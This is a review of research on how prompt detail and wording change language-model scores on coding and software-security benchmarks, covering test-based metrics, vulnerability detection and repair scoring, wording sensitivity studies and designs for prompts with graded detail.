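# How prompt specificity affects large language model performance on security and code-correctness tasks

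## What a prompt tells a model, and how coding and security answers are scored

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a large language model to get an answer. Prompt specificity is the amount of task-relevant information in a prompt. In programming, it ranges from a bare request to fix a function to a full description of what the code should do, where it goes wrong and what kind of mistake caused the failure. Researchers measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for checking the answers. A model's score depends partly on how specific the prompts are.

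Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, asked why models that do well on general programming problems do worse on specialised ones. The models may lack knowledge of the field, or the prompts may leave out details that the models need. A low score alone does not show which is the cause, and neither does an overlooked security fault or a failed repair.

### Information, wording and working instructions

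Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a security fault in a web shop's function for looking up customers by surname. If the developer adds that the fault is in the line that builds the database query, the model no longer has to work out where it is.

If the developer instead replaces "fix the vulnerability in this function" with "please repair the security flaw in the code below", only the wording changes. Wording sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when a prompt is rephrased or reformatted but keeps its meaning. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) points out that wording alone can change scores enough to reorder model rankings.

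The developer can also tell the model how to work by giving it a role ("you are a security expert"), telling it to reason step by step, or saying that the matter is urgent. None of these adds a fact about the shop's code. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) treats format, persona and urgency as separate factors for a similar reason.

Real prompts do not always fit neatly into these categories. An instruction to reason in steps becomes information if one of the steps is "check whether the surname reaches the query unaltered", because that step reveals the fault. "Write secure code" looks like advice on how to work, but it also adds a requirement for the answer. A prompt is under-specified when it leaves out such a requirement. For example, a request that does not mention security is under-specified if the experimenter scores the answer with security tests.

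### The fields of a prompt

Experimenters usually assemble prompts from a template with separate slots, or fields, which they can fill or leave out. For the web shop's function a template might look like this:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the model should do | Repair the vulnerability in this function. |
| Code | The program text to work on | The function that looks up customers |
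| Location | Where the fault is, by file, function or line | The fault is in the line that builds the query. |
| Hint | What kind of fault to expect | The weakness is SQL injection. |
| Output format | The form of the answer | Return only the corrected function. |

Published templates divide the prompt differently. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for repairing vulnerabilities, has prompt components for the role and task, the structure of the input, the reasoning steps, the output format, background knowledge and the vulnerable function. The knowledge component contains both details of the vulnerability and an example of an earlier, similar one, so an experimenter who removes it removes both.

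Most of the information in a prompt for new code is in the task description, since there is no fault to locate. Zi and colleagues split such prompts into a preamble with imports and helper functions, a description in ordinary language, and a signature, which is the line that gives the function's name and inputs.

The code field can reveal a location even when the location field is empty. If the prompt contains one function from a large project, the model can infer that the fault is probably in that function. Wei and colleagues call this setting a "location oracle". Oracle information is anything an experimenter takes from the known answer and puts in the prompt.

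The output format can decide the score, though it has little to do with the difficulty of the task. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, require the first line of an answer to give an exact verdict so that a program can read it. An answer with a sound analysis may still lack a readable verdict.

### Types of weakness and particular vulnerabilities

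The hint field often contains an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each type has a number and a descriptive name. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that can, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability.

CWE-89 is SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and the weakness arises when a program inserts a user's text into a query without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. One is the apostrophe, which marks where a piece of text ends. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, which is a valid name but cannot go into a query unchanged. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by typing an apostrophe followed by a condition that is always true. The database may then return everybody's records instead of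 one person's.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record describes one vulnerability in one product. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness. For example, *CVE-2023-34362*, an entry in the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a SQL injection flaw in the web application of MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product. The flaw could let an attacker access the product's database without logging in, and attackers exploited it in May and June 2023.

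As a hint, "CWE-89" gives only the type of flaw. The MOVEit description also gives the product, the affected versions and the possible damage, but no file or line of code, so a prompt can include the whole description without specifying where the flaw is.

### Writing code from a description

In this task the model receives a description of a function and writes the function. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, scored the results with unit tests, which check that a given input produces the right output and which the model does not see. They used tests instead of comparing each program with a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

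The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. Models often produce different programs when they get the same prompt again, and this run-to-run variation makes one attempt per problem a noisy measure. Chen and colleagues generate *n* programs per problem, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

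$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* programs, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. With ten programs of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over all problems. Some experimenters instead generate one program per problem using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece of text.

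A handful of tests can miss mistakes. HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, adds about 764 tests to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. Even many tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so Santos de Moura and colleagues call a program that passes "functionally plausible" rather than "correct".

### Finding vulnerabilities

Here the model reads existing code and states whether it is vulnerable. In some experiments it must also identify the type of weakness, a separate task that *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls vulnerability classification.

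The detection rate, or recall, is the share of vulnerable pieces of code that the model flags. It means little without the number of false alarms, which are benign pieces of code that the model flags. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones. The table shows how three hypothetical detectors would perform on this dataset. The last one flags 70% of the vulnerable functions and 1% of the benign ones.

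| Detector's answer | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | Sound functions cleared | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "vulnerable" | 6,968 | 0 | 228,800 | 0 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Always "not vulnerable" | 0 | 6,968 | 0 | 228,800 | 0% | 97.0% |
| Depends on the code | 4,878 | 2,090 | 2,288 | 226,512 | 70% | 98.1% |

The detector that always answers "vulnerable" finds every fault, but it also raises about 33 false alarms for each one. Anyone following up its warnings would have to read all the code, which the detector was supposed to spare them. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is low for this detector, but the detector that never flags anything scores within about a percentage point of the one that does useful work.

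Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of warnings that are right). F1 depends on how much of the test code is vulnerable. Always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 0.06 on the PrimeVul counts and 0.67 on a set in which half the functions are vulnerable. Ding and colleagues object that F1 also fails to reflect how much false alarms matter when almost all code is sound. They propose holding the false-alarm rate under a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and reporting the share of faults missed. On the PrimeVul counts, a 0.5% limit would allow 1,144 false alarms.

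They also introduced a paired test, in which the model judges a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Cichoń and Dmitruk distinguish four outcomes: the model flags only the vulnerable version (a correct pair), flags both, clears both, or flags only the fixed version (a reversed pair). A detector that ignores the code and flags functions at random with probability *p* gets a share *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs correct and the same share reversed. A coin toss therefore gets a quarter of the pairs right, and always answering "vulnerable" gets none. The net score, which is the correct share minus the reversed share, is zero for every such detector.

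This subtraction is especially useful in experiments on prompts. A hint may help a model tell faulty code from sound code, or it may only make the model answer "vulnerable" more often. Both effects raise the detection rate, but extra flags that fall equally on the faulty and sound versions do not change the net score.

### Repairing vulnerabilities

In a repair task, the model writes a patch, a change to the code that should remove the vulnerability. The experimenter may give the model the vulnerable function, or may give it the whole project and have it find the vulnerable code itself, which requires tools for opening and editing files. Wei and colleagues call the second setup end-to-end patch generation.

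A patch succeeds if the patched program passes both a security test and functional tests. The security test is typically a proof of concept, a small attack that works on the old code and should fail on the repaired code. The functional tests check that everything else still works. MITRE's surname example shows why both are needed. A patch that deletes every apostrophe may well stop the attack, but it stores O'Reilly under the wrong name. With only functional tests, a patch that changes nothing would pass even though the vulnerability remains.

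Running both tests takes a working copy of the software and an attack for each vulnerability. PATCHEVAL covers 1,000 vulnerabilities and has such an environment for 230 of them. Other methods need less setup, but Wei and colleagues criticise all of them. Comparing a patch with the developers' own fix is unreliable, because a similar patch can leave the vulnerability exploitable and a very different one can be sound. Human reviewers disagree. A language model acting as judge does not run the code and can miss even errors that stop the code from running.

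### Writing code that is both correct and secure

CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues use to test code written by models, has 119 tasks covering 31 weakness types in five programming languages. Each task description involves an operation with security implications but does not mention security. CWEval runs each generated program against a functional test suite and an attack aimed at the relevant weakness.

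func@1 is the share of programs that pass the functional tests, averaged over tasks, and func-sec@1 is the share that pass both the functional and the security tests. If 80 of 100 programs work and 60 of those also pass the security tests, the scores are 0.80 and 0.60. The difference of 0.20 is the functionality-security gap, the share of programs that work but are insecure.

Both tests have to be run on the same program, because a program that does nothing has no security weaknesses. Some older benchmarks check only security, by searching the code for known insecure patterns, so they miss insecure code that matches none of them. Attacking the program gives stronger evidence, but only about the weakness the attack targets.

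### Missing ability or missing information

One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the expected answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts the 5 and the 7 in even positions. Counting from one gives 1 instead. The original description includes examples that show which way to count. Without them, someone could write a program that counts from one and fails the hidden tests, even though they could easily have written the other version.

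When a repair prompt leaves out the fault's location, by contrast, a sufficiently able model could still find the fault by reading the code. If a model repairs the web shop's function only after the prompt includes the location of the faulty line, it was able to write the patch but did not find the fault. Giving the location removes part of the task, so the higher score measures a narrower skill.

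A description can also be so detailed that the model has little to do except translate it into code. Zi and colleagues checked that their most detailed prompts did not contain the complete solution word for word. This rules out plain copying, but the prompts could still describe the method step by step. Failure under a full description is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, provided the description contains every requirement in the tests and the answer came in a readable format. One failure followed by one success may be run-to-run variation, so experimenters compare average scores over many tasks, often with several prompts per task, ordered by how much information each contains.

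## How far scores move when only the wording changes

Adding a detail to a prompt also changes its wording. If a model repairs the web shop's function more often once the prompt identifies the faulty line, the location may have helped, or the model may do better with the new wording. Experimenters can estimate the effect of wording alone by rewording prompts without adding information. If rewording moves a score by five points, a three-point gain from an added hint is weak evidence that the hint helped.

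### Formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. Their prompts had labelled parts, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and they wrote rules for generating equivalent layouts with different separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and computed the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

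The median spread in accuracy between equivalent prompt layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023. The spread remained substantial with larger models, worked examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of layout could change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points under one layout, a different layout reversed the lead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

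The spread tends to grow as experimenters try more layouts, because it depends on the two most extreme results. The figures for ten layouts are therefore lower bounds.

### POSIX, an index based on probabilities

Suppose two models fail the same question under ten different wordings. One gives the same wrong answer every time, and the other gives ten different wrong answers. Both have an accuracy of zero under every wording and so a spread of zero, although the wording clearly affects the model that keeps changing its answer. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed a prompt sensitivity index that captures this difference. The calculation has four steps:

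1. Write *N* prompts with the same intent, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ.
2. Give each prompt to the model and keep the responses, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ.
3. For each response, find the probability that the model produces it from its own prompt, and the probability that the model produces the same text from each of the other prompts.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, ignore its sign, divide by the length of the response, and average over all pairs of prompts.

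As a formula, the model's sensitivity on one set of prompts is

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

where *L*ⱼ is the length of response *y*ⱼ in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The difference between the two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio in step 4. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the prompt sets in a dataset.

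For example, suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with the single token A under one wording and B under a second. It gives A a probability of 0.8 under the first wording and 0.2 under the second. It gives B a probability of 0.6 under the second wording and 0.1 under the first. With natural logarithms, the two terms are 1.39 and 1.79, so ψ is 1.59. If both wordings had produced A, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, ψ would still be 0.29 because the wording would have changed the model's confidence in A.

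Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They gave each question 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. On multiple-choice questions, templates had by far the largest effect. LLaMA-2-7B's sensitivity score was 1.12 for templates, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. A score of 1.12 means that changing the template typically multiplied or divided the probability per token by about three. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the template score to 0.51. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases usually mattered most.

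POSIX does not measure correctness, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence scores zero. The index can also rise when two wordings both produce programs that pass the tests, if the programs differ so much that the model is unlikely to write either one under the other's prompt. POSIX can therefore complement pass@1 but not replace it. Computing it also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of wordings.

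### Why equivalent prompts get different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an explanation inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Liu and Chu treated the log-probability of the next token as a function of this state. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

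$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0)$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the difference:

$$\left|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right|\le\left\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right\rVert\cdot\left\lVert h_1-h_0\right\rVert$$

The gradient measures how much the output changes when the hidden state changes slightly, and the last factor is the distance between the two states. If their product is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token nearly the same probability.

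Liu and Chu found that language models moved prompts with the same meaning further apart, whereas an image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the prompts' hidden states grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of gradient and distance still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that the models do not group equivalent prompts and have to learn each wording separately. When they forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity to wording fell.

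The difference can be small even when its upper limit is high, and the approximation holds only for small distances. The forced-equality test is also less informative than it looks, because making two states equal removes much of the difference that later layers could act on. The experiments provide better evidence of where two wordings diverge than of why they remain different after training. All the models had four billion parameters or fewer.

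Liu and Chu also combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and measured whether the template or the question explained more of the variation in the logits, the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The template explained more in nine of the 11 models, all except the small and medium versions of GPT-2. This result doesn't show that templates matter more than questions for getting the answer right, because a template that raises the logits of all the options by the same amount leaves the model's choice unchanged.

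The kind of rewording also matters, but the evidence on which kind matters most is mixed. In Liu and Chu's tests on open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the hidden state most, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. Chatterjee and colleagues found paraphrases the most disruptive on the same dataset. The results may differ because Chatterjee and colleagues' paraphrases could recast a whole question, whereas Liu and Chu replaced at most three words.

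Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue that prompts also push answers in particular directions. In one test, they asked models how two sentences relate, using prompts that emphasised agreement, contradiction or uncertainty, and checked whether the answers moved towards the emphasised relation. A security prompt that tells the model to look for faults could similarly raise the number of functions it flags. Such a prompt changes the emphasis of a neutral request as well as its wording, so it is a poor baseline for measuring sensitivity to wording.

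### Predicting which wordings will fail

If wording effects were predictable, experimenters could avoid bad prompts or correct for them. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSET, a dataset for testing whether these effects can be predicted. It has 11,469 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets, with nine rewordings of each. The task is to predict whether a model will answer a given wording correctly.

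On TriviaQA, the best predictors of whether a model would answer a prompt correctly were right about 66% of the time. Razavi and colleagues had trained these predictors on part of the dataset. Always predicting failure would have been right 51% to 54% of the time, judging by the published precision and recall. When asked whether it could answer each prompt, LLaMA 3.1 said yes to nearly all of them. On HotpotQA, the highest prediction accuracy was 71%, but the models answered only about 11% of the prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time.

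Razavi and colleagues also tried four measures of how specific a question's terms are, but on TriviaQA these did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the rewordings of a question are too similar in specificity for such measures to tell them apart. One would expect this if the rewordings changed a question's form but kept its information.

However, some of the rewordings changed the information. One question originally asked for the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, and the model correctly answered Khartoum. A rewording asked for the "geographical location", and the model answered "Sudan's confluence". This answer is arguably acceptable because the new question no longer required a city, but it does not match the answer key.

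### The objection that rigid scoring creates the effect

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. One such method, which Sclar and colleagues mainly used, ranks the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would have written. Another searches the response for text in a fixed format.

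Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual methods and with a second language model, the judge, that compared each response with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under that scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. For the four open models, using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order.

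The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. It reached 0.90 only when Hua and colleagues included three stronger commercial models, whose lead over the others is easier to reproduce under any template.

Human annotators then checked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each with one model's answers to all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues treat as high agreement. For the other 27%, the wording changed whether the model answered correctly. Average accuracy can remain stable while individual answers change, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

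Models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of each judging prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. When the models rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5, kappa across the five versions averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the model. Human annotators who received the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Hua and colleagues asked their judge for a simpler verdict, whether a response matched a known answer, and found nearly the same results with a different judge model. They did not test rewordings of the judge's own prompt.

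Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer questions in an exact number of words and used a program to count the words, so no judge was needed. The table gives the share of answers with the required length, averaged over 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Instruction | Correct length |
|---|---:|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% |
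| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 27.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

Switching from the top instruction in the table to the bottom one reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth. Ambiguity does not fully explain the effect of wording, because the second instruction lowered the score by 12 points even though all five human annotators read it as requiring exactly N words. Negative phrasing does not fully explain it either. In a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the score from 54.9% to 36.7%. When the requirement was a strict data format instead of a word count, the "avoid" wording gave the best result.

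### Tasks scored by running code

Unit tests accept any program that behaves correctly, however the model writes it. The closest case in Hua and colleagues' experiments is MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose scoring program recognises equivalent expressions. Rankings on MATH were equally stable with the program and with the judge, at about 0.96. The objection therefore applies little to results from running code, except where the scoring software fails to extract the program from the response or requires a particular function name. It applies much more to vulnerability detection when a program reads the verdict from a fixed place in the answer, as in Cichoń and Dmitruk's experiment.

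Results on individual coding tasks may change even when average scores are stable. On MATH, human annotators found that at least one of 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct for 32% of the sampled problems.

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, tested very small prompt changes on CWEval, a benchmark that runs both functional and security tests. They changed one or three characters, or replaced a whole token, at every position in each prompt. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder. Across three open coding models, harmful changes outweighed helpful ones.

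Run-to-run variation does not explain these results. With greedy decoding, three repetitions of each original prompt gave different test results in only 2 of 324 cases. The effects also persisted when Sternfeld and colleagues sampled more freely, generated ten programs per prompt and corrected for the large number of comparisons.

It is harder to judge how common the effects are. Each token had 18 altered versions, so a prompt of 100 to 146 tokens had about 1,800 to 2,600 variants. Sternfeld and colleagues' main chart counts a weakness as affected if at least ten variants, around half a percent, changed the outcome. Some alterations also changed the information in the prompt. The most sensitive positions were often values in worked examples, where a different character can contradict the rest of the description.

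Sternfeld and colleagues tested whether such failures are predictable by training classifiers on the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it had generated any code. Given one prompt that led to working, secure code and one that did not, the classifiers ranked the two correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better on weaknesses that require an additional check, such as SQL injection, than on those that depend on a single choice, such as a weak encryption setting.

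Tests with ordinary paraphrases have found smaller shifts in average scores. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark for designing optimisation algorithms, compared task descriptions written by Claude with versions written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 20 tasks, the Codex versions raised three of Claude Opus 4.6's scores by one to five points and lowered a fourth by five. The experimenters had chosen tasks on which the model did well on that fourth measure, so the score would probably have fallen somewhat even if wording had no effect. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated attacks on computer systems, tried only one paraphrase of each template, so it could easily have missed wordings that lower scores more. No score for GPT-4o moved by more than 0.03, but one detection rate for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 0.41 to 0.25.

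Measuring how much the generated code changes can overstate how much wording affects correctness. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases in prompts alter the structure of generated programs, but a program with a different structure may work equally well. Rewording a prompt can also turn failing code into passing code, and *From Failing to Passing* (2026) treats this as a way to improve prompts.

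### Using wording as a baseline

An experiment on added detail can also measure the effect of wording alone by testing several wordings of the same information. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) did this outside programming, with models that imitate participants in experiments. It compared three wordings of one design for the simulated participant with four different designs. Rewording moved the main score by up to 13.3 points, but the range across designs was larger in all four combinations of model and study. A range tends to grow with the number of versions, so comparing three wordings with four designs slightly favours the designs.

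Tests of rewording also need repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, the average kappa across rewordings was 0.40 with almost no randomness in sampling. Repeating the same prompt at a common sampling setting gave 0.39. If they had tested the rewordings only at that setting, they could have mistaken ordinary run-to-run variation for an effect of wording.

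## How sets of prompts with graded detail are built

An experiment on specificity needs several prompts for the same task, each with a different amount of information, or detail level. Experimenters have built these sets of prompts by adding fields to a bare prompt, cutting down a full description, writing every level by hand, or damaging a finished prompt. The levels nearly always differ in something besides information, such as length or clarity, and some methods limit these differences better than others.

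### Adding fields

Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, planned an experiment in which models repair vulnerable Java functions. They illustrate it with a function of nine lines that copies numbers into an array, a list of fixed length. Four of the lines contain only a curly bracket. The others are:

| Line | Code | Purpose |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | `public float[] toFloatArray()` | Starts a function that returns an array of decimal numbers |
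| 3 | `float[] retval = new float[size()];` | Creates an array of the right length |
| 4 | `for (int i = 0; i < size(); i++)` | Repeats line 6 for each position *i* |
| 6 | `retval[i] = ((COSNumber)getObject( i )).floatValue();` | Fetches an item, treats it as a number and stores it |
| 8 | `return retval;` | Returns the finished array |

The fault is in line 6, which treats every item as a number without checking. If an item isn't a number, the program stops with an error.

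The experiment has four templates, P1 to P4. Filled with this function, they might look like this (the example sentences are illustrative):

| Template | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | General information, the function and a request for output | "This Java function contains a vulnerability. Return a corrected version." The function follows. |
| P2 | P1 with the vulnerable lines marked | Line 6 now ends in `// BUG`. |
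| P3 | P1 with a description of the vulnerability | "The function converts items without checking their type." |
| P4 | P3 with the vulnerable lines marked | The prompt has both the description and the marker. |

The four templates cover every combination of two fields, location and hint, each either empty or filled. Suppose a model repairs 30 of 100 functions with P1 (neither field filled), 45 with P2 (location only), 40 with P3 (hint only) and 50 with P4 (both). The location then adds 15 repairs without the hint and 10 with it, while the hint adds 10 repairs without the location and 5 with it. An experimenter who tried only P1 and P4 would see a gain of 20 repairs but could not tell how much each field contributed.

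The location may help less once the prompt has a description, because the two can overlap. Only line 6 of the Java function converts anything, so a description that mentions conversion also reveals the line. The overlap depends on how detailed the description is, which Camporese and Massacci report inconsistently. Their list of templates has a "vulnerability description", but elsewhere they write that the prompt gives the type of vulnerability. If the prompt gave only the type, the model would have to do much more of the search itself in a long function with many conversions.

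They put the marker at the end of the line so that the function still compiles and the prompt can't be the cause if the model's version does not. They also plan to move the marker to wrong lines, because they suspect that models often repeat published fixes from their training data. A model that did only this would perform equally well with all four templates. Finding no significant difference would not prove equal performance, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. They therefore chose equivalence tests, which require evidence that any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance.

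Earlier repair prompts did not separate the fields in this way. Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, worked with models that continued a piece of code instead of answering a request. They used six templates on real vulnerabilities in C programs:

- One deletes the faulty code and adds nothing.
- Two delete the code and add a comment with the name of the error, in slightly different words.
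- Three keep the faulty code as a comment under the name of the error. They differ only in the style of the comment and in whether the prompt supplies the first token of the replacement.

A seventh template, used only on short programs written for the experiment, also includes an error message. All the templates for real vulnerabilities ask for new code exactly where the developers made their fix, so this set cannot be used to measure how much telling the model the location helps. Deleting the faulty code also removes information about what the function should do. In one of the short programs, the deleted code was the only sign that a greeting had to appear between paragraph tags, so a model could write a safe replacement and still fail the functional tests.

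Other studies add several details at once. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses one detection prompt that contains only the code and another that adds both a CVE and a CWE identifier, so comparing the two cannot show which identifier helped. The second prompt also changes the question from whether the code is vulnerable to whether it matches the given classification.

In a cumulative set, each prompt keeps everything in the previous one and adds one item. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) uses such a set of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The first version asks only for code that carries out a description. The next four add, in turn, rules to follow the given signature, handle invalid inputs, reason privately step by step, and cover enough edge cases to pass all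 the tests.

This set tests the rule about edge cases only in prompts that already contain the other three. Testing every combination of four rules would take 16 prompts instead of five, and each further rule would double the number. The rules also contain little information about any particular task. The rule on reasoning is an instruction about how to work, and the rule on edge cases does not specify any.

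### Cutting down a full description

Zi and colleagues started from the other end. Their method, PartialOrderEval, turns each problem in an existing benchmark into 41 prompts. They applied it to HumanEval and to 120 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. Half of the ParEval problems require code that divides its work among several processor threads. The method has five steps:

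1. GPT-4.1 writes a detailed description of the reference solution, step by step.
2. Besides checking for copied solutions, the researchers test the descriptions with one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and edit or regenerate them until pass@1 is at least 0.8.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, summarises the description in up to 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 words.
4. A random selection keeps 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, with four selections at each share.
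5. A mask removes an unbroken block of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, starting at four different places in the text.

Each problem has 41 prompts: seven summaries, 16 selections, 16 masks, the full description, and one prompt with no description. The 284 problems give 11,644 prompts in total.

One ParEval problem asks for an inverse Fourier transform, which turns a list of frequencies back into a signal. The full description has four steps: reverse the sign of the imaginary part of each number (conjugation), run the forward transform (FFT) that the program already has, reverse the signs again, and divide each result by the length of the list. The shortest summary is "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." It leaves out that the conjugation has to happen twice, but the 25-word summary includes all four steps. The longer summaries, up to 200 words, mostly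 explain why the method works and why it saves memory, so they add much more text than useful information.

Prompts made by selecting paragraphs have a different weakness. In the published example, the paragraphs are out of order and separated from their headings. The version with 80% of the paragraphs puts the one on division under the heading for the second change of sign. If a model does worse with such a prompt, the cause may be a missing paragraph or the muddled order. The masked prompts keep their order and mark the gaps with the word "REDACTED".

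Zi and colleagues test the benchmark's original prompt separately from the 41. It can include information that the full description lacks, such as the example input and expected output in the Fourier problem.

### The partial order

A partial order ranks some pairs of items and may leave others unranked. If *a* comes below *b* and *b* below *c*, then *a* must come below *c*, and nothing can come below itself. In a family ordered by descent, for example, a grandson comes below his grandmother, but two cousins are unranked relative to each other.

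Zi and colleagues write *p*₁ <ᴅ *p*₂ when prompt *p*₂ has more detail than *p*₁ according to a measure *D*. For the summaries, *D* is the word limit. For the other two methods, it is the share of paragraphs or sentences that remains. The prompt without a description, *p*_bot, comes below all the others, and the full description, *p*_top, comes above them:

$$p_{bot} <_D p <_D p_{top}$$

A 50-word summary counts as less detailed than a 100-word summary, but neither can be ranked against a prompt with 40% of the paragraphs. Two different selections of 40% can't be ranked against each other either. On this reading, 292 of the 820 possible pairs of prompts for a problem can be ranked.

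The order allows a precise question about whether more detail helps, or at least does no harm. For a model *M*, it asks whether

$$p_1 <_D p_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{eval}(M(p_1))\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\text{eval}(M(p_2))\right]$$

where eval is the result of the hidden tests and 𝔼 is its average. Nothing in the definition makes this true, so the experiment can find exceptions.

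The four repair templates also form a partial order. P1 ranks below P2 and P3, which both rank below P4. P2 and P3 are unranked relative to each other because one has only the location and the other only the description. A higher-ranked template always contains everything in the lower one, but a higher-ranked prompt in PartialOrderEval can lack text that a lower one has. For example, a prompt that has lost its last 40% of sentences still has the opening, which may be missing from a prompt that has lost only 20%. The shorter prompt ranks lower, but it may contain a sentence the model needs that the longer one lacks.

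### Writing every level by hand

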